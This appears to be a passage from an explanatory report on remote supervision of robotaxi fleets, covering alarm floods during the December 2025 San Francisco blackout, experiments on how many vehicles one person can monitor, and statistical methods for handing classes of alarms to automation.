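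Hickert and colleagues fixed the team at the size that cooperative vehicles needed and found that cooperation improved reliability by an average of 3.67 "nines", where each nine means a tenfold drop in unsupervised merges. That team size favours cooperation because it was too small for unconnected vehicles. The paper also defines one term of the formula as both a rate and an average time. This may be a slip in notation, but anyone who wants to use these reliability figures for staffing should recalculate them first.

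One team for all three counties needed fewer people than three separate teams, and the difference grew as the reliability target rose. Each separate team must keep spare people for its own busiest moment, and these moments rarely coincide when they are independent. A storm over all of southern California would remove much of this benefit.

The staff numbers depend heavily on assumptions about who needs supervision and when. The study assumes that only merging vehicles need it and that vehicles handle everything else alone, including roadworks and police officers. It also assumes that the supervisor drives the vehicle through the merge, which most American operators do not allow at any speed. It assumes that supervisors are ready within five seconds, based mainly on studies of people who were sitting in the vehicle, and that they move from one merge to the next without a pause or a break.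 The study therefore supports the idea that people can cover many vehicles if they attend only to brief, predictable moments, but it does not show how many people a robotaxi company needs.

### When alarms share a cause

If a power cut makes the example fleet raise ten times as many alarms as usual, or 3,770 an hour, six supervisors can answer only 720 of them each hour. The backlog then grows by about 51 vehicles a minute. Erlang C can't be used in this case because it applies only when supervisors can keep up.

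The backlog eventually grows more slowly, but only because vehicles that are already waiting send no new requests. At these rates, the queue would level off with about 810 of the 1,000 vehicles standing still, each for more than an hour.

This danger barely shows in long-run averages. One such hour in a month raises the average from 377 alarms an hour to about 382, and the formula would still give five supervisors. If requests were truly independent, the fleet would raise between 47 and 79 of them in most ten-minute periods, and would never reach 600. Requests with a shared cause are not independent, so calculations based on a normal day do not predict such a surge.

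For a fleet, a flood begins when requests arrive faster than the people on duty can answer them. The limit used in plants, ten alarms in ten minutes, does not suit such short requests.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a vehicle first requested confirmation from a supervisor that it could go, and waited in place for the answer.

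Waymo (2026) gave the fullest account of the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on emergency services.

| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's vehicles cross them without notable trouble | Waymo |
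| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the substation have to move a Waymo vehicle out of the way | SFMTA |
| 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling vehicles because some of its own buildings have lost power | Waymo |
| 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo vehicle, which delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
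| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to clear a street near a fire, and are still on hold ten minutes later | SFMTA |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6–8 p.m. | Reports of stopped vehicles reach their peak | SFMTA |

Waymo's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement it published three days later. But the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, which formed a backlog, and some vehicles stood at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation rule out of caution during its early deployment. The rule had worked in smaller outages, and the company was now adapting it to the size of its fleet.

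A rule that vehicles must ask a supervisor at every doubtful signal can become dangerous as the fleet grows. The requests take up little of the supervisors' time when a company has a few dozen vehicles, but with hundreds in one city, a power cut produces hundreds of requests at once.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the commission's definition, a vehicle could not proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Only 829 vehicles were in the area, so some stopped more than once. Waymo says the count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, so it overstates the effect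 of dark signals, but the company has not said by how much.

Waymo's staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 vehicles and first responders moved two, a spokesman told KQED, but the city has records of at least four incidents in which first responders moved vehicles. The city also counted 42 reported incidents with driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo vehicles blocked public transport.

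The surge also reached Waymo's phone line for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually texted the locations of blocked streets to Waymo's chief executive, as Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) recounts.

Waymo has not published the number of requests or the length of the waits. If each of the 7,000 crossings had produced a 30-second request, they would have taken about 58 hours of work in total. Seventy supervisors, the number on duty worldwide two months later, could do that in 50 minutes if they had nothing else to do. The total work was therefore probably manageable. The waits more likely arose because too many requests came at once, each took longer than usual, or too few of the people on duty could answer them.

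CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gave a different explanation, reporting that the vehicles lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. Waymo's filing describes a surge of requests that reached its supervisors and were answered slowly, and does not mention a lost connection. Some vehicles may have had both problems, but a network failure alone would not explain why requests piled up with the supervisors.

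### What critics said and what Waymo changed

Philip Koopman, a driverless vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure", apparently not a fault in the vehicles' software. He argued that the company could not help so many vehicles at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began to have trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake. He said in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for rules that guarantee backup remote staff.

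The timeline supports Koopman's view of the suspension. Signals had been dark for five hours before requests surged, and Waymo took almost another hour to stop its service. A suspension also takes time to have an effect. Waymo's managers told a city hearing in March 2026 that the company had let passengers finish their trips, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and reports of blocked streets peaked only after the suspension. But until 5 p.m. the company could see that its fleet was mostly coping, and a suspension would have left people in a dark city with fewer ways to get home.

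In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith also criticises the design of the service. He argues that a vehicle that simply pauses in a live traffic lane while it waits for a person has not reached an acceptable minimal risk condition. On the industry's scale of automation, he would arguably place such a vehicle at level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the vehicle can make itself safe.

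Smith also suspected that the queue was badly managed. He had seen companies in the industry with poor systems for sorting, assigning and reassigning requests when there are more than the available staff can handle, and he warned that this can make delays spiral beyond what the shortage alone would cause. Pictures from the blackout showed some robotaxis blocking others. To free them, someone has to work out which vehicle must move first, which is hard if the system treats every vehicle as a separate case. Smith labelled these points as speculation and wrote most of them before Waymo had explained the backlog. Waymo's later account is consistent with them, but the company did not say how it ordered its queue.

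Waymo told the commission that it had made two changes by the end of January. Its system now alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that vehicles there request help less often. At the March hearing, product director Chinmay Jain said that vehicles with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also described better staffing for major incidents and a triage system for operational problems, but gave no figures for the extra staff.

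These changes address the cause that Waymo identified, but nobody outside the company has shown how they perform in another blackout of that size. Waymo vehicles were again involved in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, and the mayor then asked California for statewide standards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). That evening did not test the blackout measures, because a holiday crowd causes different problems from a power cut.

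### The floods of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo paused its service across the Bay Area at about 11 a.m. The company said it had followed the storm for hours and had already reduced its fleet, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026). Even so, the mayor counted at least five vehicles stranded in flooded streets.

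The scene resembled the blackout, but there is no evidence that a shortage of supervisors caused it. A vehicle at a dark signal needed only a confirmation to drive on, whereas a vehicle in deep water may have no safe way forward, however quickly someone answers. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the vehicles as seemingly unable or unwilling to drive through water, and Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May after some drove into flooded roads. One passenger said that even with staff working on the problem, it took half an hour of failed attempts to get her car to the right-hand lane.

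Waymo acted earlier for the next storm. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that it paused its service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, after several days of talks with the city about the forecast. The forecast made this possible, but a substation fire gives no such notice, so the operator has to recognise an alarm flood from the alarms themselves.

### Measures for a flood

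An operator can recognise a flood quickly. The example fleet normally raises about 63 alarms in ten minutes and would almost never reach 100 by chance, but a tenfold surge would produce 100 in less than two minutes. The operator could start its emergency measures automatically when the count reaches 100 within ten minutes, adjusting that limit for the time of day, instead of waiting for a manager to notice the queue.

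The most effective measure is to apply one answer to many vehicles. If a single confirmation that a district has lost power settled all the additional requests, the example fleet would return to 377 alarms an hour. If a fifth of the additional requests still needed individual answers, the fleet would produce about 1,056 alarms an hour, and nine supervisors could just keep up. However, a wrong shared answer could release hundreds of vehicles, whereas the wrong answer on East Oltorf Street in Austin released one. A shared answer should therefore cover a defined area, expire after a short time and leave each vehicle to check its own junction for pedestrians, police officers and signals that have come back on.

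Regional context works differently, by reducing each vehicle's uncertainty. Suppose a traffic signal is 50 times as likely to look dark on a vehicle's cameras when it is dark as when it is working. If only one signal in 1,000 is normally dark, a signal that looks dark has about a 5% chance of being dark, so requesting help is sensible. If the vehicle has data showing that 90% of the district's signals have lost power, the chance rises to 99.8%. The data must be current, because power returns to some streets before others.

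Reserve staff can help with the requests that need individual judgement. The example fleet would need at least 32 supervisors during the surge, compared with six on duty. If the other 26 took 15 minutes to start work, about 490 vehicles would be waiting by then, and clearing them would take roughly another 50 minutes. Reserves are therefore most useful if they are already at their desks doing other work and hold the right certificates. An operator with several centres can borrow people from a city where nothing is wrong. McNamara told Markey that Waymo can already move work between its four centres if one fails.

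An operator can also put fewer vehicles on the road. In its letter to Markey, Zoox says it monitors how busy its supervisors are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers requests to another centre. If the operator relied on fleet reduction alone, it would have to cut the example fleet from 1,000 vehicles to about 127 for as long as the surge lasted to keep the mean wait near four seconds with six supervisors. Vehicles with passengers cannot leave the road immediately, so the operator should stop accepting new trips at the first sign of a flood, when the decision is still easy to reverse.

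The remaining vehicles need an orderly way to stop. During the blackout, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and then brought vehicles back to their depots in waves. Telling vehicles to pull over works best while they are still moving, because each then needs only an empty space at the kerb. Once a vehicle is stuck inside a junction, someone has to free it first. A time limit on unanswered requests would help keep vehicles from getting stuck. Like the Aurora trucks that Interiano describes, a robotaxi could stop waiting and park before it reaches the next dark junction, if there is somewhere to park.

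When vehicles get stuck, the order in which supervisors answer them matters more than the average speed of the queue. A supervisor who answers requests in order of arrival may spend half an hour on vehicles parked in quiet streets while an ambulance waits behind another stuck vehicle. Vehicles that block emergency services should come first, followed by those that hold up other robotaxis, since one answer can then set several moving. Supervisors can only prioritize this way if reports from the street reach them, so the emergency telephone line needs its own staff, who stay available during a surge in vehicle requests. SFMTA wants companies to rehearse such events with the city, using plans that grow with their fleets. A rehearsal could replay the requests of 20 December, scaled to the current fleet, and measure how long the last vehicle waits.

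## Whether one person can stay aware of many vehicles

A supervisor deciding which stuck vehicle to free first needs to know what is happening to the others. Psychologists call this situation awareness. The most relevant experiment suggests that one person can watch five to seven driverless vehicles well. Robotaxi companies report up to about 40 vehicles per person, but their supervisors mostly answer requests rather than watch the vehicles.

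### Three levels of awareness

The usual definition of situation awareness comes from the American engineer Mica Endsley, who in 1995 divided it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and foreseeing what will happen next. Each level depends on the one before.

Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance*, give the example of a vehicle that requests clearance to continue along a street where a puddle reflects the nearby buildings. The supervisor has to see the puddle and the buildings, recognise that the shapes in the water are reflections, and conclude that the vehicle will not hit anything if it drives on.

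The wrong answer about the school bus in Austin could have come from a failure at any level. The supervisor may not have seen the stop arms, may have seen them without realising that the bus was loading, or may not have foreseen that children could still cross.

Distance makes all three levels harder to reach, because the supervisor sees the street through a camera, a data link and a screen. Mutzenich (2022) considers it inevitable that a remote person has less awareness than someone in the vehicle. Wong and Seet (2017), in *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision*, describe a rescue robot competition in which one supervisor did not know the robot's camera was pointing to one side. The robot had more collisions, and the team wasted over half of its time.

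### How researchers measure it

One way to measure awareness is to pause a simulation and ask people questions about it. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), researchers recruited 66 people to work with two unmanned ground vehicles. They paused the simulation five times to ask about each vehicle, with one question for each level of awareness. Researchers can check the answers against the simulation, but the pauses interrupt the work, and the first round of questions shows people what to look for in the next. An operator could use the method on recordings but not on live traffic.

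Asking people to rate their own awareness is easier. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) collected such ratings after each trial of an experiment with hazards at eight positions around a ground vehicle or 14 around an aircraft. Participants also reported the hazards they had noticed. These reports are an important check on the ratings, because people who miss a hazard do not know it and may rate their awareness highly. In a simulated control room where 15 people each supervised ten automated trucks, several thought ten was manageable if nothing else went wrong, but several missed incoming alarms.

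A third method is to plant failures and count how many of them people detect. *Simultaneous Remote Monitoring of Multiple Automated Vehicles* (Shoffner and Feng, 2024) found that people detected failures about as accurately with two simulated vehicles as with one, but had a higher workload. Of the three measures, detection is the closest to what an operator needs. However, people who expect failures in a short test probably look harder than they would on an ordinary shift.

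The extra workload in Shoffner and Feng's early results suggests that accuracy would eventually fall as more vehicles were added, but two vehicles are too few to show at what number. Results for other robots vary. Wong and Seet cite one study in which workload was significantly higher with four robots than with one or two, and another in which the significant rise came at eight.

### The Coventry experiment

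Earlier estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person could supervise ranged from two to 12, partly because many studies combined watching with fixing problems. Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University in England tested larger numbers in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025). Their participants only had to identify vehicles that needed help and assign them to an imaginary second operator.

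The 24 participants were experienced drivers who had done little monitoring. Each watched three, five, seven and nine vehicles in separate 15-minute trials. Each vehicle appeared as a simulated video of driving around Coventry, and the videos were shown side by side on a 50-inch screen. A text message and a timer next to each video showed the reason for any stop and how long the vehicle had been stationary. A coloured border showed the vehicle's own assessment of its situation.

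The vehicles stopped often, for about 20 seconds on average, mostly for ordinary reasons such as traffic lights. About every ten minutes, each vehicle made a longer stop designed to prompt an intervention. The vehicle might request help, stay stopped after the lights turned green, get blocked in at a junction or stop without giving a reason. The researchers measured monitoring performance, decisions, workload and situation awareness.

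| Vehicles watched | Stops designed to prompt an intervention, per trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4–5 | Tendency to intervene needlessly |
| 5 | 7–8 | Highest awareness, monitoring in its best range |
| 7 | 10–11 | Monitoring still in its best range |
| 9 | 13–14 | Manageable for a short time |

According to the paper's abstract, people could handle temporary surges to nine vehicles without a significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports that performance "dropped considerably" at nine. Both could be true if the drop was visible but too uneven across the 24 people to be statistically significant. The nine-vehicle trials began with all nine and lasted 15 minutes, so they did not test a sudden increase from five vehicles to nine.

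The needless interventions with three vehicles suggest that giving supervisors fewer vehicles does not automatically make them more accurate. The university suggests that the task was too easy and made people over-alert. Each unnecessary handover would take up a second person's time and might delay a vehicle that was about to move.

The range of five to seven also depends on the display's help. Participants intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle requested it and left the vehicle alone 94% of the time when it did not. Much of their success therefore came from following the vehicles' messages, so the result is weaker evidence of how well people notice problems that a vehicle has not detected.

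The vehicles were also unusually busy. Each made six prompting stops per hour, about 16 times the alarm rate in the example fleet of 1,000 vehicles. People might manage more vehicles if each required less work, but they would then spend most of their time watching scenes in which nothing happens.

### A timer and a ten-second alert

In the same experiment, the border around a video normally turned amber once the vehicle had been stationary for ten seconds. Bogg and Birrell (2026) tested this alert in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* by leaving it out of one long stop near the end of each trial. Half of these stops were designed to prompt an intervention, and half were ordinary stops that participants should have ignored. The researchers expected participants to miss more problems without the alert.

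Instead, people intervened more often without the alert, in both kinds of stop. The alert therefore reduced needless interventions, but also ones that may have been needed. Bogg and Birrell attribute this to a human preference for acting over waiting and to the tension of an unresolved situation. They think the amber border reassured people that the vehicle was aware of its situation.

The instructions suggest a simpler explanation. The researchers told participants that amber meant a stop the vehicle expected to be temporary, and that green meant the vehicle was not stationary. If the border stayed green during the altered stops, it contradicted both the video and the running timer, so it was reasonable for participants to suspect a fault. The altered stops also always came last for that vehicle, so their timing could explain some of the difference.

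The timer may have encouraged interventions too. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene (a correlation of 0.83), whether or not it needed help. Stops to pick up or drop off passengers lasted 45 seconds on average and accounted for 54% of all needless interventions. Participants could not see how boarding was going and asked for updates or a view of the cabin. Unlike a timer, a message such as "passenger still boarding" would give them a reason to wait.

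Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle send a confirming message when all is well and no message when it is unsure. This might work for five vehicles on one screen. With 40 vehicles, a supervisor would have to notice which message was missing, so an unsure vehicle should raise an alarm instead.

### Long quiet watches and sudden returns

Fifteen-minute trials cannot show how attention holds up over a shift. People who watch for rare events detect fewer of them as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour.

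Remote supervisors work much longer than that. Interiano writes that Aurora's supervisors work 12-hour shifts and must leave their desks during breaks. May Mobility gives its supervisors a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, and Tesla uses software to detect inattention. These measures are sensible, but the companies have not published data on whether supervisors' accuracy falls during a shift.

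A supervisor who answers requests does not have to search for rare events, because an alarm shows where to look. But the supervisor must then take over a task that someone else, or the automation, has been doing, which is difficult. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and Louw studied it in drivers taking back control from an automated car. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman warns that after a long period of inactivity, a remote safety driver may react slowly to a misbehaving vehicle.

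A remote supervisor has to work out a new situation with every request, whereas a driver who takes back control has at least been sitting in the same car. In the example fleet, five supervisors would each handle about 75 requests an hour. Wong and Seet point out that every switch to another robot takes effort and time, because the person has to rebuild an understanding of that robot's situation.

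### What a supervisor needs on opening a case

Schrank and colleagues designed a workplace for the "technical supervisor" that Germany requires for highly automated vehicles. Under German law, the vehicle must bring itself safely to a stop before the supervisor can intervene, and the intervention must not be time-critical. The supervisor may then approve a manoeuvre, switch off the automated driving or contact the passengers.

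The workplace has seven screens, three of which show live video from the vehicle. The others show the vehicle's technical condition and schedule, the list of open requests, a map with nearby vehicles, and a detailed view of the vehicle's immediate surroundings on a touchscreen. The supervisor can call the police or rescue services from the request screen.

The researchers tested it with 34 people who had the professional background that German law requires. Participants approved a proposed manoeuvre, set points for a vehicle to drive through or chose another route. In some trials they also did a memory task to simulate the load of other work. Even with the extra task, they gained sufficient awareness and resolved the scenarios quickly. However, the test covered only a few routine situations that participants had practised, and a memory task does not compete for visual attention as a second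 street scene would. The results are therefore only weak evidence about handling several vehicles.

Live video also starts too late to show how a situation arose. A short recording of the seconds before the stop could show, for example, a school bus pulling up and its arms folding out. The supervisor needs to know why the vehicle stopped and what it will do after each possible answer. People in the truck simulator also asked for alarms ranked by importance, so they would know when to drop one task for another.

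A good view matters more if the vehicle cannot be relied on to catch a bad answer. All seven companies told Senator Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that the investigation of the Austin case casts doubt on this.

### Why 40 vehicles per supervisor is possible

The Coventry figure is the number of vehicles one person can watch at once, while Waymo's figure of roughly 40 vehicles per person is the number that may call. Tesla's letter uses the word "monitor", but its supervisors monitor the queue of requests and connect to a vehicle only when the software assigns them one.

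At the example fleet's alarm rate, 43 vehicles would raise about 16 alarms an hour. If each took 30 seconds to handle, the supervisor would be busy for eight minutes an hour and would look at one street at a time. By contrast, a Coventry participant had at least three streets on screen for the whole trial.

If 1,200 to 1,600 of Waymo's vehicles were moving at a given time in February 2026, Waymo would have needed about 170 to 320 people on duty, instead of 70, for each person to watch five to seven vehicles.

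Some robot teams have even more vehicles per supervisor. *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (Mobility Engineering, 2024) describes research involving Oregon State University that showed one person could supervise more than 100 ground and aerial robots without an undue workload. A swarm's supervisor can follow the group as a whole because the robots share a mission. But robotaxis carry different passengers to different destinations, so one vehicle's progress reveals little about another's problem.

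Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, criticise commercial plans for one person to supervise more than 30 vehicles. They warn that this would fragment the person's attention and make them less aware and less able to intervene in time. The objection is strong if a company relies on that person to notice trouble, but weaker if vehicles reliably stop and request help. Neither the Coventry result nor the companies' ratios show whether one person can safely supervise 40 vehicles that do this.

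### Whether anyone needs to see the whole fleet

Supervisors who see only one request at a time can miss a cause that many requests share. During the San Francisco blackout, a question about a dark signal would have looked much the same as on any other day. The danger came from the number of such questions, which no single street view could show. A single view also could not show which robotaxi to move first when several blocked one another, the problem Smith raised.

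Vehicles also don't report every problem. Koopman argues that the first serious safety concern with remote assistance is that the vehicle has to recognise when it needs help. He gives the example of a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian after a collision. Less serious problems can go unreported too. In the truck simulator, roadworks slowed the trucks without raising an alarm, and supervisors found this harder to diagnose than events that came with a message.

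The main argument against having one person watch a whole fleet is that nobody can follow 40 scenes. A supervisor who looked at each vehicle for two seconds would see it only once every 80 seconds. Even constant watching would not prevent most collisions. The Coventry participants took an average of 13 seconds to respond, during which a vehicle at 25 mph travels about 145 metres. They probably spent some of that time waiting to see whether a stopped vehicle would move, but a collision can happen in much less time. People who watch also intervene when they shouldn't, as the trials with three vehicles showed.

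The German law rests on the principle that a vehicle that has stopped safely can also wait while a person studies the scene. On this view, a supervisor needs good awareness of one vehicle for a short time and no awareness of the rest. The blackout showed that this argument is weaker when many vehicles stop at once. A single vehicle waiting at a junction is only a nuisance, so a supervisor who sees just one has no reason to treat it as urgent, even when dozens are waiting at the same time and can block ambulances.

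The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of awareness. Wong and Seet distinguish knowledge of each robot's location, activity and surroundings from knowledge of how the overall mission is going. One person cannot have the first kind for 40 vehicles at once. The second requires only a summary, such as where vehicles have stopped, what they are requesting and how long they have waited. A summary can reveal a power cut or a cluster of blocked vehicles, but not a vehicle that drives past a school bus without requesting help. A person glancing at 40 screens would probably miss that too.

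### One person for the pattern, others for the cases

A fleet operator can therefore have one person follow the whole fleet while others answer requests. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at roadworks, describes a control centre with a remote coordinator and separate operators for driving and for system tasks. It also notes that if a person responsible for several vehicles has to deal with one of them, somebody else must look after the rest, which makes this separation useful. The Coventry experiment avoided the problem similarly, by having participants pass each case to another operator.

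The coordinator needs a different display from the other supervisors. In the truck simulator, people found a chart of the trucks' spacing in time more useful than a map, because their task was to keep the flow even. A robotaxi coordinator's display could list, for each district, the number of requests of each type, the usual number for that hour and the longest wait. It should also show stopped vehicles that have not requested help.

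Counting requests by district can reveal a problem that is hard to see in the fleet's total. Suppose the example fleet's 63 requests in ten minutes come evenly from 20 districts, about three from each. A local power cut that adds nine requests raises the total to 72, which is within normal variation, but it raises the affected district's count from three to 12. If requests were independent and equally frequent day and night, one of the 20 districts would reach 12 by chance only about once every three days.

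Software can do this counting and raise an alarm, so the coordinator doesn't have to watch constantly through long quiet periods. The coordinator then works out whether the cause is a power cut, a parade or a faulty map, and decides what to do for all the affected vehicles. Supervisors could take turns as coordinator so that nobody spends a whole shift waiting for a pattern to appear. The relative cost also falls as operations grow, because one coordinator adds a fifth to a team of five but only about 6% to a team of 16.

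*Introducing ROADS* measures how one operator copes with parallel requests, so it does not show how much sooner a coordinator would recognise a shared cause. Waymo's Event Response Team could provide the coordinator, since its duties already include operational resilience. But a team member cannot follow the fleet while talking to the police about a collision, so the role needs its own person on each shift. That person also needs the authority to stop new trips, because waiting for a manager's approval could add to a delay like the one before Waymo suspended its service in the blackout.

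## Handing a class of alarms to automation

A coordinator and better displays help people deal with alarms, but someone still has to answer each one. An operator can reduce that work by giving automation one class of alarms at a time, in five steps:

1. Choose a class that is frequent, that people answer consistently, and in which a wrong answer is easy to reverse.
2. Run the automation in shadow mode, where it records its answers but vehicles receive only the supervisors' answers.
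3. Set a limit on harmful errors and collect enough cases to show that the automation stays within it.
4. Go live while people check a sample of the answers.
5. Fix in advance the events that will send the class back to people.

Robotaxi companies have published no measurements from handing a class of alarms to automation. The closest evidence comes from intensive-care wards and from security operations centres, where analysts review alerts about possible attacks on computer networks.

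### Choosing the class

Automating a frequent class of alarms saves more work than automating a rare one, and the evidence needed to trust the automation accumulates faster. If an operator needs 30,000 cases before it trusts the automation, collecting them takes under two weeks for a class that comes up 100 times an hour, but almost three and a half years for one that comes up once an hour.

Automating alarms where a wrong answer can be reversed limits the harm while the operator is still learning. A wrong answer about a dirty cabin is easy to correct, but a wrong "no" about a school bus may not be. Blocked lanes fall in between, because a vehicle that edges around a van on a quiet street can usually stop again.

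To measure consistency, the operator can have two supervisors separately answer the same question about the same recordings. If they disagree in 5% of cases, the question may be unclear or the cameras may not show the answer. Automation that learns from those supervisors will learn their disagreement, so the operator should fix the question or the camera view before automating.

By these tests, cabin checks are a good class of alarms to automate first, and school-bus alarms are a poor one. An operator can also wait too long to automate a class. Waymo had people confirm dark traffic signals until a blackout produced more requests than they could answer quickly.

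An overall score is a poor guide to which classes of alarm to automate. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI agent on 794 security cases. The agent recognised 97.1% of the real incidents and rejected 73.4% of the false ones. For repeated password-guessing attacks, the figures were 99.3% and 61.0%. For wrongly configured systems, they were 94.0% and 82.7%, so the agent saved more work there but missed 6% of the real incidents.

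An average success rate can hide failures on rare kinds of trouble. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), an agent caught 217 of 220 alerts from the two most common kinds of attack and missed all three from a rare kind. Three cases prove little, but having so little evidence is also a reason to leave such alarms with people.

The software must also recognise which alarms belong to the class. If it mistakes a child asleep on the back seat for a coat, it will treat a dangerous situation as a harmless question about litter. The operator should count such mistakes as errors of the automation, even if the answer would have been right for a coat.

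### Settle, dismiss or pass to a person

The automation can respond to an alarm in its class in three ways. It can settle the alarm by sending the vehicle an answer, such as a path around a parked van. It can dismiss the alarm if no answer is needed, perhaps because the van has driven off. Or it can pass the alarm to a person.

The third option makes this a form of selective prediction, in which a model answers only when it is confident enough. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. The confidence threshold, like the alarm threshold, follows from the losses. If a harmful error is as bad as M checks by a supervisor, the automation should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 1/M. If M is 1,000, it must be more than 99.9% sure.

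Suppose the model reaches this level in 600 of 1,000 alarms. It answers those and passes the other 400 to people. If its probabilities are accurate, it makes fewer than one error on average. A stricter threshold means fewer errors but more work for people. The rule assumes that the person would answer correctly and that the model's probabilities are right. A model can give a wrong answer a high probability when a scene is unlike any it has learned from, so the operator has to test the answers as well as read the probabilities.

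Settling an alarm and dismissing one need separate thresholds because their errors do different harm. A wrong dismissal leaves a vehicle or passenger without help, while settling an alarm with the wrong answer can set a vehicle moving. If the evidence meets neither threshold, the alarm should go to a person.

### Running in shadow mode

In shadow mode, the automation must record its answer before it receives the supervisor's, and the supervisor must not see the automation's answer. Otherwise one could influence the other, making them appear to agree more than they do. The operator also has to leave the automation unchanged during the test, because 30,000 cases spread over six versions provide little evidence about the sixth.

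Supervisors are sometimes wrong. If they are wrong in 1% of cases and the automation in 0.01%, then 30,000 cases will produce about 300 disagreements, nearly all of them caused by supervisors' mistakes. Reviewers can settle many of these using the next minute of video or the depot's inspection of the cabin. They should also review cases where the two agreed, especially if the automation learned from supervisors' answers, because it may have copied their mistakes. At 10 seconds each, reviewing all 30,000 cases would take about 83 hours.

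Tests on old recordings need to keep events in order. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, trained their software on earlier security alerts and tested it on later ones. Shuffling the alerts would have let the software learn from attacks that happened after the alerts it was tested on. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, recommend the same practice after reviewing 119 publications. They found that few of the systems described had been tested in live operation.

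Shadow mode doesn't show what the automation's answer would have led to, because the vehicle follows the supervisor's answer. If the supervisor sends a vehicle left around an obstacle and the automation would have sent it right, the video shows only the left side. Simulation can fill part of this gap.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the automation makes no harmful errors in n independent cases. If its true rate of harmful errors is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 5%, pn is about 3, and the bound is about 3/n.

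To show that harmful errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers, the operator needs 30,000 cases without a harmful error. If half of the example fleet's 377 alarms an hour are routine, the fleet collects 30,000 cases in about 160 hours, or just under a week. Each harmful error found raises the number of cases needed.

| Harmful errors found | Cases needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 | Hours of alarms |
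|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 159 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 252 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 334 |

The automation has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If it makes one harmful error in 30,000 answers on average, it has only a 37% chance of making no harmful errors over 30,000 cases. At one in 100,000, the chance is 74%. The operator should set the length of the test beforehand, because if it restarts the count after every error, the automation will eventually pass by luck.

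Whether 1 in 10,000 is strict enough depends on the class of alarm. At 188 alarms an hour, that rate would allow about 165 harmful errors a year. That might be acceptable if the errors send cabins to the depot unnecessarily, but not if they let vehicles drive past school buses.

A limit on the share of wrong answers can also be too easy to meet when real problems are rare. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large security centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts came from real attacks. Software there could dismiss every alert, including those from real attacks, and be wrong only about once in 10,000 alerts.

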